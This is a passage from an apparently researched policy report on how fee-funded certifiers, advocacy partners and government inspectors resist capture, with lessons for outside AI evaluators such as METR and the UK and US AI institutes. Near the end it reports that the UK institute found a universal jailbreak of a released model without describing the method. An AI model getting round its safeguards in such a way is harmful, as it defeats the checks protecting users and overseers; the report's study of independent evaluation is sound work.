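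These supports may now be weakening. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join, but some think a system designed for large reactors may not suit small ones. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, partly because the industry's own safety culture is so strong. If the threat of NRC action helped to create that culture, inspecting less often risks weakening it.

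### What matters more than non-profit status

All four bodies are non-profits, so legal form can't explain the differences between them. The table compares their incentives.

| Body | Can a dissatisfied company go elsewhere? | Who is hurt most by leniency? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Yes, to another accreditor or a state agency | Patients | CMS and state inspectors |
| Marine Stewardship Council | Yes, to another certifier | Fish stocks and misled shoppers | Paid objections, and a separate body that accredits certifiers |
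| SBTi | It can drop its target | The public | Mostly critics and the press |
| INPO | Only with great difficulty | People near the plant, and all the other members | The NRC |

INPO differs most from the others in the first two columns. Because members can't easily leave, INPO is unlikely to lose their fees by reporting honestly. Shared liability also gives the other members a reason to demand honesty. A hospital, by contrast, loses little when an accreditor is lenient with a distant hospital, and may even prefer a lenient accreditor for itself.

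Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially when nobody has measured strictness the same way in all of them. But they suggest that a fee-funded certifier should first make it hard for companies to leave and have someone else repeat its inspections unannounced. Separating standard-setting from certification also helps, provided neither body earns more when the standard is weaker.

AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO work. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably lead to public anger at all of them and new laws affecting them all. But no law makes one developer pay for another's accident, and a developer can get most of its insurance and customers without joining a safety body. The new reactor companies' reluctance suggests that an INPO for AI that began with voluntary membership would probably attract the companies that least needed it.

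## Environmental groups as partners of companies

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American non-profit of scientists, lawyers and economists, has worked closely with companies since 1990. It helps them design environmental commitments and refuses their money, much as METR refuses payment from AI developers. Its long record is a good test of how far refusing payment protects a group's independence.

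### EDF and McDonald's

In the 1980s McDonald's served its burgers in foam clamshell boxes, which many Americans saw as a symbol of waste. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) approached the company in 1989, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*, and in August 1990 they set up a joint task force on solid waste. Its four McDonald's representatives and three from EDF worked almost full-time for six months. These details come from McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994), a transcript of testimony by Robert Langert, McDonald's director of environmental affairs, in a libel case the company brought against two London activists.

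The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) took no payment from McDonald's, and the company could not use the group's name in promotion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*. McDonald's did not have to follow EDF's advice. Each side paid its own expenses, and EDF could leave if it thought McDonald's was acting in bad faith. McDonald's gave EDF access to its restaurants, records and suppliers, and EDF's three team members each worked a day in a restaurant.

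EDF later turned these terms into a standard agreement, described in *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (Fastiggi, 1999). The company's confidential data stay confidential, but either side can add a dissenting statement to the final report, and EDF can still campaign and describe the project as it sees fit. METR had less freedom, because OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

EDF's freedom to disagree mattered within three months. McDonald's was about to extend a foam recycling scheme to all its American restaurants when EDF's director, Fred Krupp, told the president of McDonald's USA that he would publicly refuse to endorse it, according to a business-school case from WDI Publishing. After several days of argument, the company announced on 1 November 1990 that it would replace its foam boxes with paper-based wraps, which took up 90% less space. Recycling would have missed most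 of the foam, because customers carried about 60% of the packaging out of the restaurant.

The task force's final report, in April 1991, listed 42 measures, including tests of composting and recycled materials. By June 1993 the list had grown to 80, and McDonald's had introduced more than 40 of them, according to a statement by Langert on McSpotlight.

### Who measured the results

McDonald's mostly measured its own progress and reported it to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). In a 1999 EDF press release, the two jointly announced that over ten years McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled a million tons of cardboard boxes and cut restaurant waste by 30%.

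Most of that cut probably came from recycling cardboard, and only a small part from dropping the famous foam boxes. Before the changes, the company's American restaurants sent 2 million pounds of garbage a day to landfills and incinerators, according to the Roanoke Times. At that rate, they would have thrown away about 3.65 million tons in ten years. The packaging savings equal about 4% of that total and the recycled cardboard about 27%. The comparison is rough, because the chain was growing and the packaging figure may include takeaway wrappers.

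The evidence on whether paper was better than foam also came from studies McDonald's had commissioned. One in the 1970s favoured foam over cardboard boxes, and McDonald's switched to foam. Another in 1991 favoured paper wraps over foam, after the company had already announced its switch back to paper. Both could be right, since a thin wrap uses much less material than a cardboard box. Even so, outsiders would trust a study more if McDonald's had not paid for it.

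The final report had two authors with different interests. In the libel case, McDonald's own barrister remarked that the report's tone was favourable to the company and asked Langert who had written it. Langert replied that both sides had written and signed it. A jointly written report can be accurate, but readers can't tell what EDF would have written alone.

### The protesters' account

Many campaigners thought EDF had taken credit for their work. In a *witness statement* for the activists' defence, Lipsett (1993), a researcher for the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, describes how the "McToxics" campaign began in 1987. Local groups held more than 200 protests that October, and supporters later posted used boxes back to McDonald's. Time's *One Big Mac Hold the Box* reported that children were boycotting McDonald's and that Berkeley, Portland and Glen Cove had banned the foam.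 McDonald's senior vice-president, Shelby Yastrow, said the company still saw "no reason to change".

A week after the announcement, Montague wrote in *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure From Kids* (1990) that McDonald's had brought in EDF "only at the bitter end when the jig was up." The Clearinghouse's successor, CHEJ (2018), recalls that young protesters were angry with EDF for not sharing the credit.

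The protests explain why McDonald's wanted to change anything. *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* (2018), the Environmental Defense Fund's (EDF's) own summary, says the company was under public pressure. (Despite the title, the summary puts the savings at $6 million a year, which would take more than 160 years to reach $1 billion.) But in October 1990 the pressure was pushing McDonald's towards recycling foam rather than dropping it. The environmental writer Donella Meadows thought the recycling programme was meant to head off local bans. By refusing to endorse the programme, EDF made it much less useful for that purpose.

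Lipsett adds that complaints from the public and from EDF's own staff and board had hardened the group's position. If so, EDF was a tougher partner because other groups were ready to attack it for being weak. The talks were private, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* complained that neither EDF's 200,000 members nor the wider public could follow them.

### EDF's rule on corporate money

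The Environmental Defense Fund used to state its rule on corporate funding without exceptions. In its older brochure *the power of partnerships*, a vice-president said, "We accept no funding from our corporate partners."

According to its current *Corporate giving policy*, the Environmental Defense Fund takes nothing from fossil fuel companies anywhere. In the United States, it does not actively seek corporate donations, and it refuses them from companies that it works with or that its American advocacy or lawsuits affect. Its *Cause marketing and fundraising requests*, a separate page for companies that want to raise money for the group, also excludes a dozen industries, including carmakers, chemicals and mining.

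Outside the United States, EDF can accept corporate gifts after a review. It refuses gifts from companies that are involved in its lawsuits or advocacy, or that stand to gain directly from that advocacy. It can accept a gift from a partner unless the gift would impair its ability to work with the company or influence the company's behaviour. This has to be judged case by case.

EDF has sensible reasons for accepting corporate gifts abroad. In some countries companies are a main source of charitable money, and local donors can help a foreign group gain acceptance or even meet a legal requirement. The weakness is that EDF's regional directors approve the gifts, although their own programmes may need the money. For a gift from a multinational, the executive director must also agree. An auditor working in several countries would do better to apply its strictest rule everywhere, since a global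 company could otherwise pay through a foreign subsidiary.

### Walmart and the Walton family

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began working with Walmart on the company's environmental performance in the mid-2000s and opened an office near its headquarters. EDF took no money from Walmart. But according to Grist, by 2012 it had received more than $53 million from the Walton Family Foundation, which the family of Walmart's founder controls. The foundation's 2011 grant of $13.7 million was about 15% of EDF's budget. At the time, the family owned about half of Walmart's shares and held three seats on its board.

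The foundation also began supporting the fee-funded Marine Stewardship Council in the year the Council agreed to certify some of the fish Walmart sold.

EDF's spokesman told Grist that checking every donor's shareholdings would be "simply prohibitive". In *Why EDF celebrates Walmart's environmental gains*, Murray replied that the grants paid for work on habitats and conservation and were on the public record. Sam Walton, a member of the family, sat on EDF's board, but trustees had to withdraw from decisions about businesses they were affiliated with. Murray also pointed to results, such as Walmart's promise to cut 20 million metric tons of greenhouse gases from its supply chain.

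The argument about cost doesn't apply to a donor this large. EDF would not need to examine thousands of portfolios to notice that the family behind 15% of its budget owned half of its partner. It could ask only donors who give more than, say, 1% of its budget whether they own a large stake in any partner. Restricting the grants to habitat work helps less than it seems to, because losing $13.7 million a year would hurt the whole organisation.

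EDF's failure to tell readers about the Waltons' grants was harder to defend than the grants themselves. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a critic of large retailers, found that EDF staff told readers they took no money from Walmart but did not mention the Waltons. The New York Times corrected an article that repeated the claim. The claim was true, but it omitted the fact readers most needed to judge EDF's praise of Walmart. Neither critic identified a finding that EDF had changed to please the family.

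Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Environmental Defense Fund Incorporated* show that the Walton Family Foundation still funds EDF, with $9.7 million in 2024 and 2025. The Waltons own about 44% of Walmart, which is worth around $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A 0.1% change in the share price is worth about $440 million to them, far more than all the grants to EDF that these critics counted. EDF also helped Walmart set a target of removing a billion tons of emissions from its supply chain by 2030. Walmart announced in 2024 that it had already met the target, based on its suppliers' own reports.

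### The methane studies

Gas companies have helped pay for research that EDF organised, which is another way around a rule about donations. Natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, so leaks can cancel out much of the climate benefit of burning gas instead of coal. In 2013 a team led by David Allen at the University of Texas published measurements from 190 American gas sites. EDF and nine energy companies paid for the study, and the companies gave the researchers access. The companies' money went to the university's research, not to EDF.

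The team measured leaks and vented gas directly at the equipment, then scaled up the results to the whole country. It estimated that gas production released about 2.3 million metric tons of methane a year, or 0.42% of the gas produced. The industry welcomed this estimate, which was slightly below the official one.

In 2018 Ramón Alvarez of EDF and his co-authors published a synthesis in *Science* with a very different result. They relied mainly on measurements of whole sites, many taken downwind, and compared their totals with aircraft readings over nine gas-producing regions. Foundations and individual donors paid for EDF's part of the work.

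| | 2013 study | 2018 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Gas production only | The oil and gas supply chain, from wells to local distribution |
| Main method | Measurements at individual pieces of equipment | Measurements of whole sites, checked from aircraft |
| Access | Sites of nine participating companies | Many sites measured from outside the fence |
| Methane released per year | 2.3 million metric tons | 13 million metric tons |
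| Share of gas produced | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| Compared with the official estimate | Slightly lower | About 60% higher |

The second percentage includes pipelines and processing plants, so it is not directly comparable to the first. Production alone accounted for 7.6 million metric tons in the synthesis, or about 1.3% of the gas produced. That is still about three times the 2013 figure, although the synthesis figure includes oil wells, which the 2013 study did not cover.

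The low estimate may have come from how the team measured emissions rather than from the companies' money. A few badly leaking sites produce a large share of all emissions, and a team that measures one valve at a time can miss gas escaping from a faulty tank. If 95 of 100 sites leak one unit each and the other five leak 20 each, the true average is 1.95 units, but a team that visits 20 sites at random has a 32% chance of missing all five and reporting an average of 1.

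Relying on companies for access made this problem worse. The 2013 team could visit only companies that had agreed to take part, and these may have run cleaner sites than the rest. An engineer who had helped develop one of the team's instruments also argued that a faulty sensor had made some readings too low, which the team disputed. Either problem could have biased the results without anyone deliberately altering them.

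EDF deserves credit for leading the work that contradicted a study it had helped to pay for. The later work was valuable because it used a different method and did not depend on the same companies' permission. If EDF had hired another team to repeat the 2013 measurements at the same sites, it might have got the same low result.

### Groups that accepted company money

Other environmental groups took money from companies or their executives. The table gives the best-known cases.

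| Group and company | Money | What the company gained | The group's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club and Clorox, from 2008 | About $1.3 million over four years | The club's logo on Green Works, a range of plant-based cleaning products | Greener products would reach ordinary supermarkets |
| Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy, 2007 to 2010 | More than $25 million from the gas industry, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive | A better-funded campaign against coal, gas's main competitor in power generation | Coal was dirtier, and the club already opposed it |
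| The Nature Conservancy and BP, up to 2010 | Nearly $10 million in cash and land | A seat on the group's council of business leaders, and a link with a trusted name | Protecting land near oil and gas fields requires energy companies' cooperation |
| Conservation International and McDonald's, from 1990 | Donations but no consulting fee | Advice on suppliers, and help with its public image | Its projects drew on many funders, and a huge buyer can change how its suppliers behave |

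The Sierra Club's deal with Clorox came closest to selling a certificate, because the club's payment depended partly on sales. This gave the club a reason to want the products to sell, whether or not they were greener than the alternatives. Some members objected strongly, including the leaders of the Florida chapter, whom the club suspended in 2008. The club attributed the suspension to long-running infighting.

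The gas money was much larger, and the Sierra Club kept it secret from most of its members. Some members were fighting gas drilling near their homes while the national organisation accepted the industry's donations. Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010, ended the arrangement and turned down about $30 million more. The club disclosed the donations only in 2012, after a reporter asked about them. The money probably did not change the club's view of coal, which it had opposed for years. The greater risk was that it would criticise gas too little.

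Members of The Nature Conservancy learned the scale of BP's support for the group from the Washington Post in May 2010, while BP's well was still spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The group's defence has some merit, since BP operated in places the group wanted to protect. But it could have negotiated with BP over land without accepting the company's donations, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with McDonald's over waste.

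*Leveraging Purchase Power to Preserve Biodiversity* (Jost, 2008) explains that Conservation International advised McDonald's and did not claim to monitor or verify its operations. The group wrote guidelines for buying fish from healthier stocks. By 2005, McDonald's reported that it had moved more than 18,000 metric tons of purchases to better sources, but no third party had verified this figure. The two also developed an environmental scorecard for suppliers.

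The scorecard covered direct suppliers' water and energy use, waste and air pollution, but not what their chickens ate. In 2006 Greenpeace, which accepts no corporate money, accused McDonald's of selling chicken fed on soy from cleared Amazon rainforest. Protecting rainforests was central to Conservation International's mission, and it had worked with McDonald's for 16 years, but an outside group brought the problem to public attention.

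### The Amazon soy moratorium

McDonald's responded by pressing its supplier Cargill, one of the world's largest grain traders, to stop using soy from threatened rainforest. In July 2006 the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from land in the Amazon cleared after that date. They later moved the cut-off to July 2008, to match Brazil's forest law.

Traders and campaigners monitored this commitment together through a working group that included Greenpeace, WWF and the traders' associations. The Brazilian government joined later. The group used satellite images to find soy growing on recently cleared land, and the traders then had to refuse soy from those farms. Outside auditors also checked the traders' purchases.

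In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Holly Gibbs and colleagues found that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the soy moratorium, compared with about 1% by 2014. Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly, which could explain some or all of the fall. To isolate the moratorium's effect, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues compared land suitable for soy with other land, inside and outside the Amazon, in a 2020 paper in *Nature Food*. They estimated that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, give or take 9,000.

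The agreement covered only the fields where soy grew, not whole farms, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields. It also didn't protect the Cerrado, the savannah next to the Amazon, where soy farming continued to spread.

Political opposition did more damage to the agreement than these gaps did. Farmers complained that the traders were punishing them for clearing land legally. In August 2025 investigators at Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the agreement and began examining it as a possible cartel, which led to conflicting rulings. On 1 January 2026 a law took effect in Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, that denied tax breaks to companies in such agreements. Within days the traders' main association announced that its members were leaving the agreement.

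The moratorium lasted almost 20 years because the traders' customers wanted it, but nothing obliged the traders to stay once membership became expensive. AI developers that made a joint safety commitment could similarly be accused of acting as a cartel. The commitment would be much harder to break up if a law required or explicitly permitted it.

### Designing a commitment and certifying it

A group that helps to write a company's commitment is badly placed to certify that the company has kept it, even if the company does not pay the group. The group wants its project to succeed, and a public failure would embarrass it too. It may also miss problems it overlooked when it helped to write the commitment, because it would probably check for the risks it thought of then.

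Lipsett describes an early example from 1987, when makers of foam packaging promised to stop using CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, and EDF welcomed this as a victory. The replacement was another gas from the same family, and the industry had persuaded regulators to rename it. Krupp said he did not condone the word games but defended the industry for acting responsibly. His defense had some merit, because the new gas did much less damage. But he had helped negotiate the deal, so a reader who wanted to know whether the industry had kept its promise needed to hear from someone who had not.

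AI evaluators can be in the same position. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea that developers should commit in advance to strengthening safeguards as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic credited METR with helping to develop the company's first policy of this kind. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Although it refuses fees, it still has an interest in showing that such policies work.

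The Illinois act's ban on financial interests would not cover this tie. The EU's rule against platform auditors that have recently provided related services comes closer to covering it, and an AI law could adopt that rule and state that unpaid advice counts. This would leave fewer qualified auditors, so a one-year limit might be sensible. The adviser could still explain to the auditor what the commitment was meant to achieve and where a company might try to evade it.

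Separating the group that helps to write a commitment from the group that monitors it matters less when outsiders can check the result. Greenpeace helped to negotiate and monitor the soy moratorium, but farmers and journalists could also look at satellite images to see whether a field had been forest in 2008. An AI developer's promise that its model was not trained on a certain kind of data, or that it waited for a safety team's approval, could be nearly as easy to check if an auditor had the records. Checking a promise to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low requires judgement, so someone other than the group that helped to write it should decide whether the developer has kept it.

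## Government auditors and the evidence on capture

Government inspectors seem well placed to judge whether a company has kept its promises, because they don't need its next contract and a law can let them enter premises and demand records. But governments also want jobs, tax revenue and useful products from the companies they inspect, and inspectors have budgets and careers to think about. Some economists have argued since the 1970s that regulators usually end up serving the industries they regulate, though the evidence supports a milder version of this claim.

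### How governments pay their inspectors

Taxes pay for the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two government bodies that test AI developers' models before release. A developer can't cut off this money itself, but it can lobby the politicians who control it. Other agencies charge a fee for a service, such as reviewing a new drug, or collect a levy from every company they oversee, as the PCAOB does for audits in the United States.

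A levy protects an inspector only if companies can't switch inspectors. American banks can switch supervisors by changing the type of licence they hold. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That is close to the EU's 15% threshold for a private auditor's fees from one client. The bank failed in September 2008. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) note in *Inconsistent Regulators* that a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action by the bank's regulators.

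Companies can influence an agency even when its budget is secure. Its staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry or need company engineers to explain the technology. Ministers may also press the agency to be lenient with a large employer.

### Stigler's theory

The classic statement of the pessimistic view is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want the state's power to compel because it can keep out competitors or hold up prices. They often get it because each company has a lot at stake and each voter has very little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. The quotas were worth a great deal to refiners, but $25 was too little to make most people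 study oil policy.

Stigler's statistical evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail journeys were long (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and together they explained about half the variation in limits between states. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors explained about a quarter, and road quality was no longer statistically significant.

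These results show that interest groups had influence, but not that an industry controlled its regulator. Farmers and railroads wanted opposite things, and each got some of what they wanted. A legislature that cared only about the public would also have kept heavy trucks off weak roads. A critique in ProMarket objects that the phrase "as a rule" is an overstatement.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea. The article is mostly about industries that want regulation, while a safety auditor's usual problem is a company that wants less of it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive".

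### Asking for proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. A common piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it got older, but this was only one interested lawyer's prediction.

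Stigler's method has a similar weakness, because he told researchers to work out a law's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things instead:

- an account of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
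- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Some famous cases fail this test. Historians had long attributed a 1927 decision not to expand the American radio spectrum to pressure from existing broadcasters. A chapter in the book found no evidence of such pressure, but did find that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the editors' definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", since people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Even the editors' best example, the board that once controlled entry to the American airline business, doesn't clearly meet it. Their standard is right for accusing a particular agency of capture, but too strict for designing a new agency. An inspector who sincerely comes to share the industry's view can be as lenient as one who has made a deal,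 and nobody will ever find proof of intent.

The editors are more persuasive on what to do about a captured agency. Regulation is still worth having if its benefits exceed its costs plus the losses from capture. An inspectorate that could prevent $500 million of damage a year, but costs $100 million and loses $150 million of its value through leniency, still leaves the public $250 million better off. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture is rarely bad enough to justify abolishing an agency.

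### Bank examiners who took turns

The best measurement of leniency among government inspectors comes from American banking. After a law passed in 1994, federal and state examiners took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Both applied the same rules and rated each bank's overall soundness. A bank couldn't choose which examiner came next, and the timetable didn't depend on its health, so any consistent difference in the ratings should have come from the examiners.

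Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then undid part of this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners had the most room for judgement. Auditors of online platforms in the EU were likewise most lenient on the vaguest duties.

Later events suggest that the federal examiners' tougher ratings were often right. Banks on which federal and state examiners disagreed most were more likely to get into severe trouble. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the aid they had received in the financial crisis. One of the four researchers worked at the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, part of the system the study found to be tougher, but the fixed timetable would have made it hard to slant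 the main comparison.

The reasons for the leniency were less sinister than Stigler's theory would predict. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because a crackdown on a bank would reduce local lending. They were also more lenient where their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including examiners' hopes of a job at a bank. By Carpenter and Moss's test this isn't capture, because nobody showed that the banks caused the leniency, even though some of the banks that got lenient inspections failed.

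The study also shows that having two inspectors take turns can weaken supervision. Before the 1994 law, both could examine a bank in the same period. When they began to alternate, supervision became more lenient overall because the stricter examiner was absent half the time.

### Drug-review fees and deadlines

The drug industry pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to check its products, and these fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million. Taxes used to pay for drug reviews, and companies and patients complained about the delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies, and in exchange the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The usual target is now ten months, or six for urgent drugs.

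A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't reward approval. But the fee program expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry before Congress renews it. If Congress didn't renew the program, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers, which gives it a reason to keep the industry happy with the system as a whole.

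Faster reviews did not obviously make drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Of the drugs approved in the eight years before companies began paying user fees for reviews, 3.1% were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference could easily be due to chance.

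The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of the capture book, and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need a severe warning later or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant link in their own analysis. Carpenter's team found the pattern again in a 2012 follow-up. If the researchers are right, reviewers who were running out of time settled doubts in the company's favour. An AI evaluator who gets a new model a few days before its release is under the same pressure, no matter who pays for the evaluation.

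### How Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the government, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

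Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of its authorised employees had failed to pass on concerns. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

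The crashes show what happens when an agency delegates so much that it can no longer tell whether the work is good. They don't show that all delegation is dangerous, because air travel became much safer over the decades in which manufacturers did a lot of this work. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who do it and penalises managers who interfere with them. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new planes every other week, while government inspectors issue them in the weeks between. As with the bank examiners, this lets the agency compare the two sets of findings.

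### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic has compared the METR staff who now work inside the company to resident bank examiners, who are government supervisors working full-time at a large bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had such teams at some of the world's biggest banks before the 2008 crisis but did not foresee it. Its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim worked through the summer of 2009 with eight of the New York Fed's senior officers.

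Their confidential report described supervisors who deferred to the banks, looked less hard for problems as a result and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor recalled, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark and he refused. The public saw the report only because a commission investigating the crisis obtained it and put it online.

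The New York Fed didn't depend on fees from these banks, since the Federal Reserve funds itself mainly with interest from its own investments. Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told the Senate that he had found a great deal of timidity at the New York Fed, but no evidence that it put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He offered two main explanations for the timidity.

One was that examiners needed the banks' help to understand what they were looking at. Around 1980, when Beim was building a business in a new kind of financial contract, a team from the New York Fed came to his office to learn about it. He spent several hours with them, but they left with only an elementary understanding. A bank has to hand over its data, but its staff don't have to explain it, and they are less likely to help an examiner who has been harsh with them.

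The other explanation was the hope of a better-paid job. An examiner with ten working years left might earn $200,000 a year more at a bank. If being agreeable raised the chance of getting that job by five percentage points, it would be worth 0.05 × $200,000 × 10, or $100,000. Beim wanted Congress to ban supervisors from working in the industry for three years after they left. For this examiner, the ban would leave only seven years to work at the bank, cutting the value to $70,000.

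Beim gave no direct evidence that job prospects had influenced anyone, and research on the question is mixed. Three of the researchers from the bank-examiner study used CVs to trace supervisors' careers and found that more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks may value expertise more than past favours. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in a 2018 study that American patent examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them.

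The report relied on what the New York Fed's own staff believed, and Beim had no other agency to compare it with. The report also did not clearly change the New York Fed's culture. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an outspoken examiner at Goldman Sachs who had secretly recorded her colleagues, but denied that her findings were the reason. In *Senate Hearing 113-570*, the chair referred to reports that the New York Fed had gone back to "business as usual".

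These examiners could demand documents by law, and the banks couldn't send them away. METR's staff have no such legal power at Anthropic, so they have more reason to be agreeable.

### The British and American AI institutes

The two AI institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. No law obliges a developer to show either of them a new model or to act on what they find.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
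|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | Small: in 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government business with the developers | 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover AI in public services | 2025 Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
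| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | No permanent director |

At recent exchange rates, the British budget is nearly nine times the American figure. That pays for the expertise that understaffed state bank examiners lacked, but it doesn't make the institute independent of ministers. Its directors are officials in a government department, and in November they addressed a public letter to the head of the government, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

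The British government also wants AI companies to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a single package intended both to expand British AI firms and to protect the country from threats. State bank examiners were lenient with banks when the local economy was weak, and a country that hopes AI will revive its economy has a similar reason for leniency. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. If the institute became a regulator, developers might stop showing it their models voluntarily, so Parliament would have to give it a right of access at the same time.

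CAISI's mandate creates a conflict of interest. The agency began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and when the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, the Commerce Department also gave it the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were weaker and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but CAISI's duty to defend American companies makes it a less convincing judge of their rivals.

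Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its choice of director, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as he was starting the job, and turned to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre still had no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

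Congress may write CAISI into law. A House committee approved a bill in June that would do this and authorise funding for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though Congress would still have to provide the money. A draft bill that month would also have had the centre's director, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, license private verifiers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do little for its independence if the Secretary could still replace the director at will.

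### When the developer decides what a test means

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of voluntary testing. The UK institute judged it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. In six hours, its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But it released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

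Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on, and that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release. This gives the institute slightly too little credit, because it found a serious flaw before release, which OpenAI then worked on. Outsiders also learned that nobody in government had confirmed the repair, which a private tester under a confidentiality agreement might have been unable to tell them.

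The criticism is still right that developers hold the power. An evaluator that finds a flaw but can't check the repair hasn't finished the audit. The government could fix this without taking over every release decision. It could require developers to give the institute the final version of a model and a minimum number of days to retest any safeguard that had failed. It could also require them to publish their reasons if they release a model against the institute's advice.

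### When the government has a quarrel with the developer

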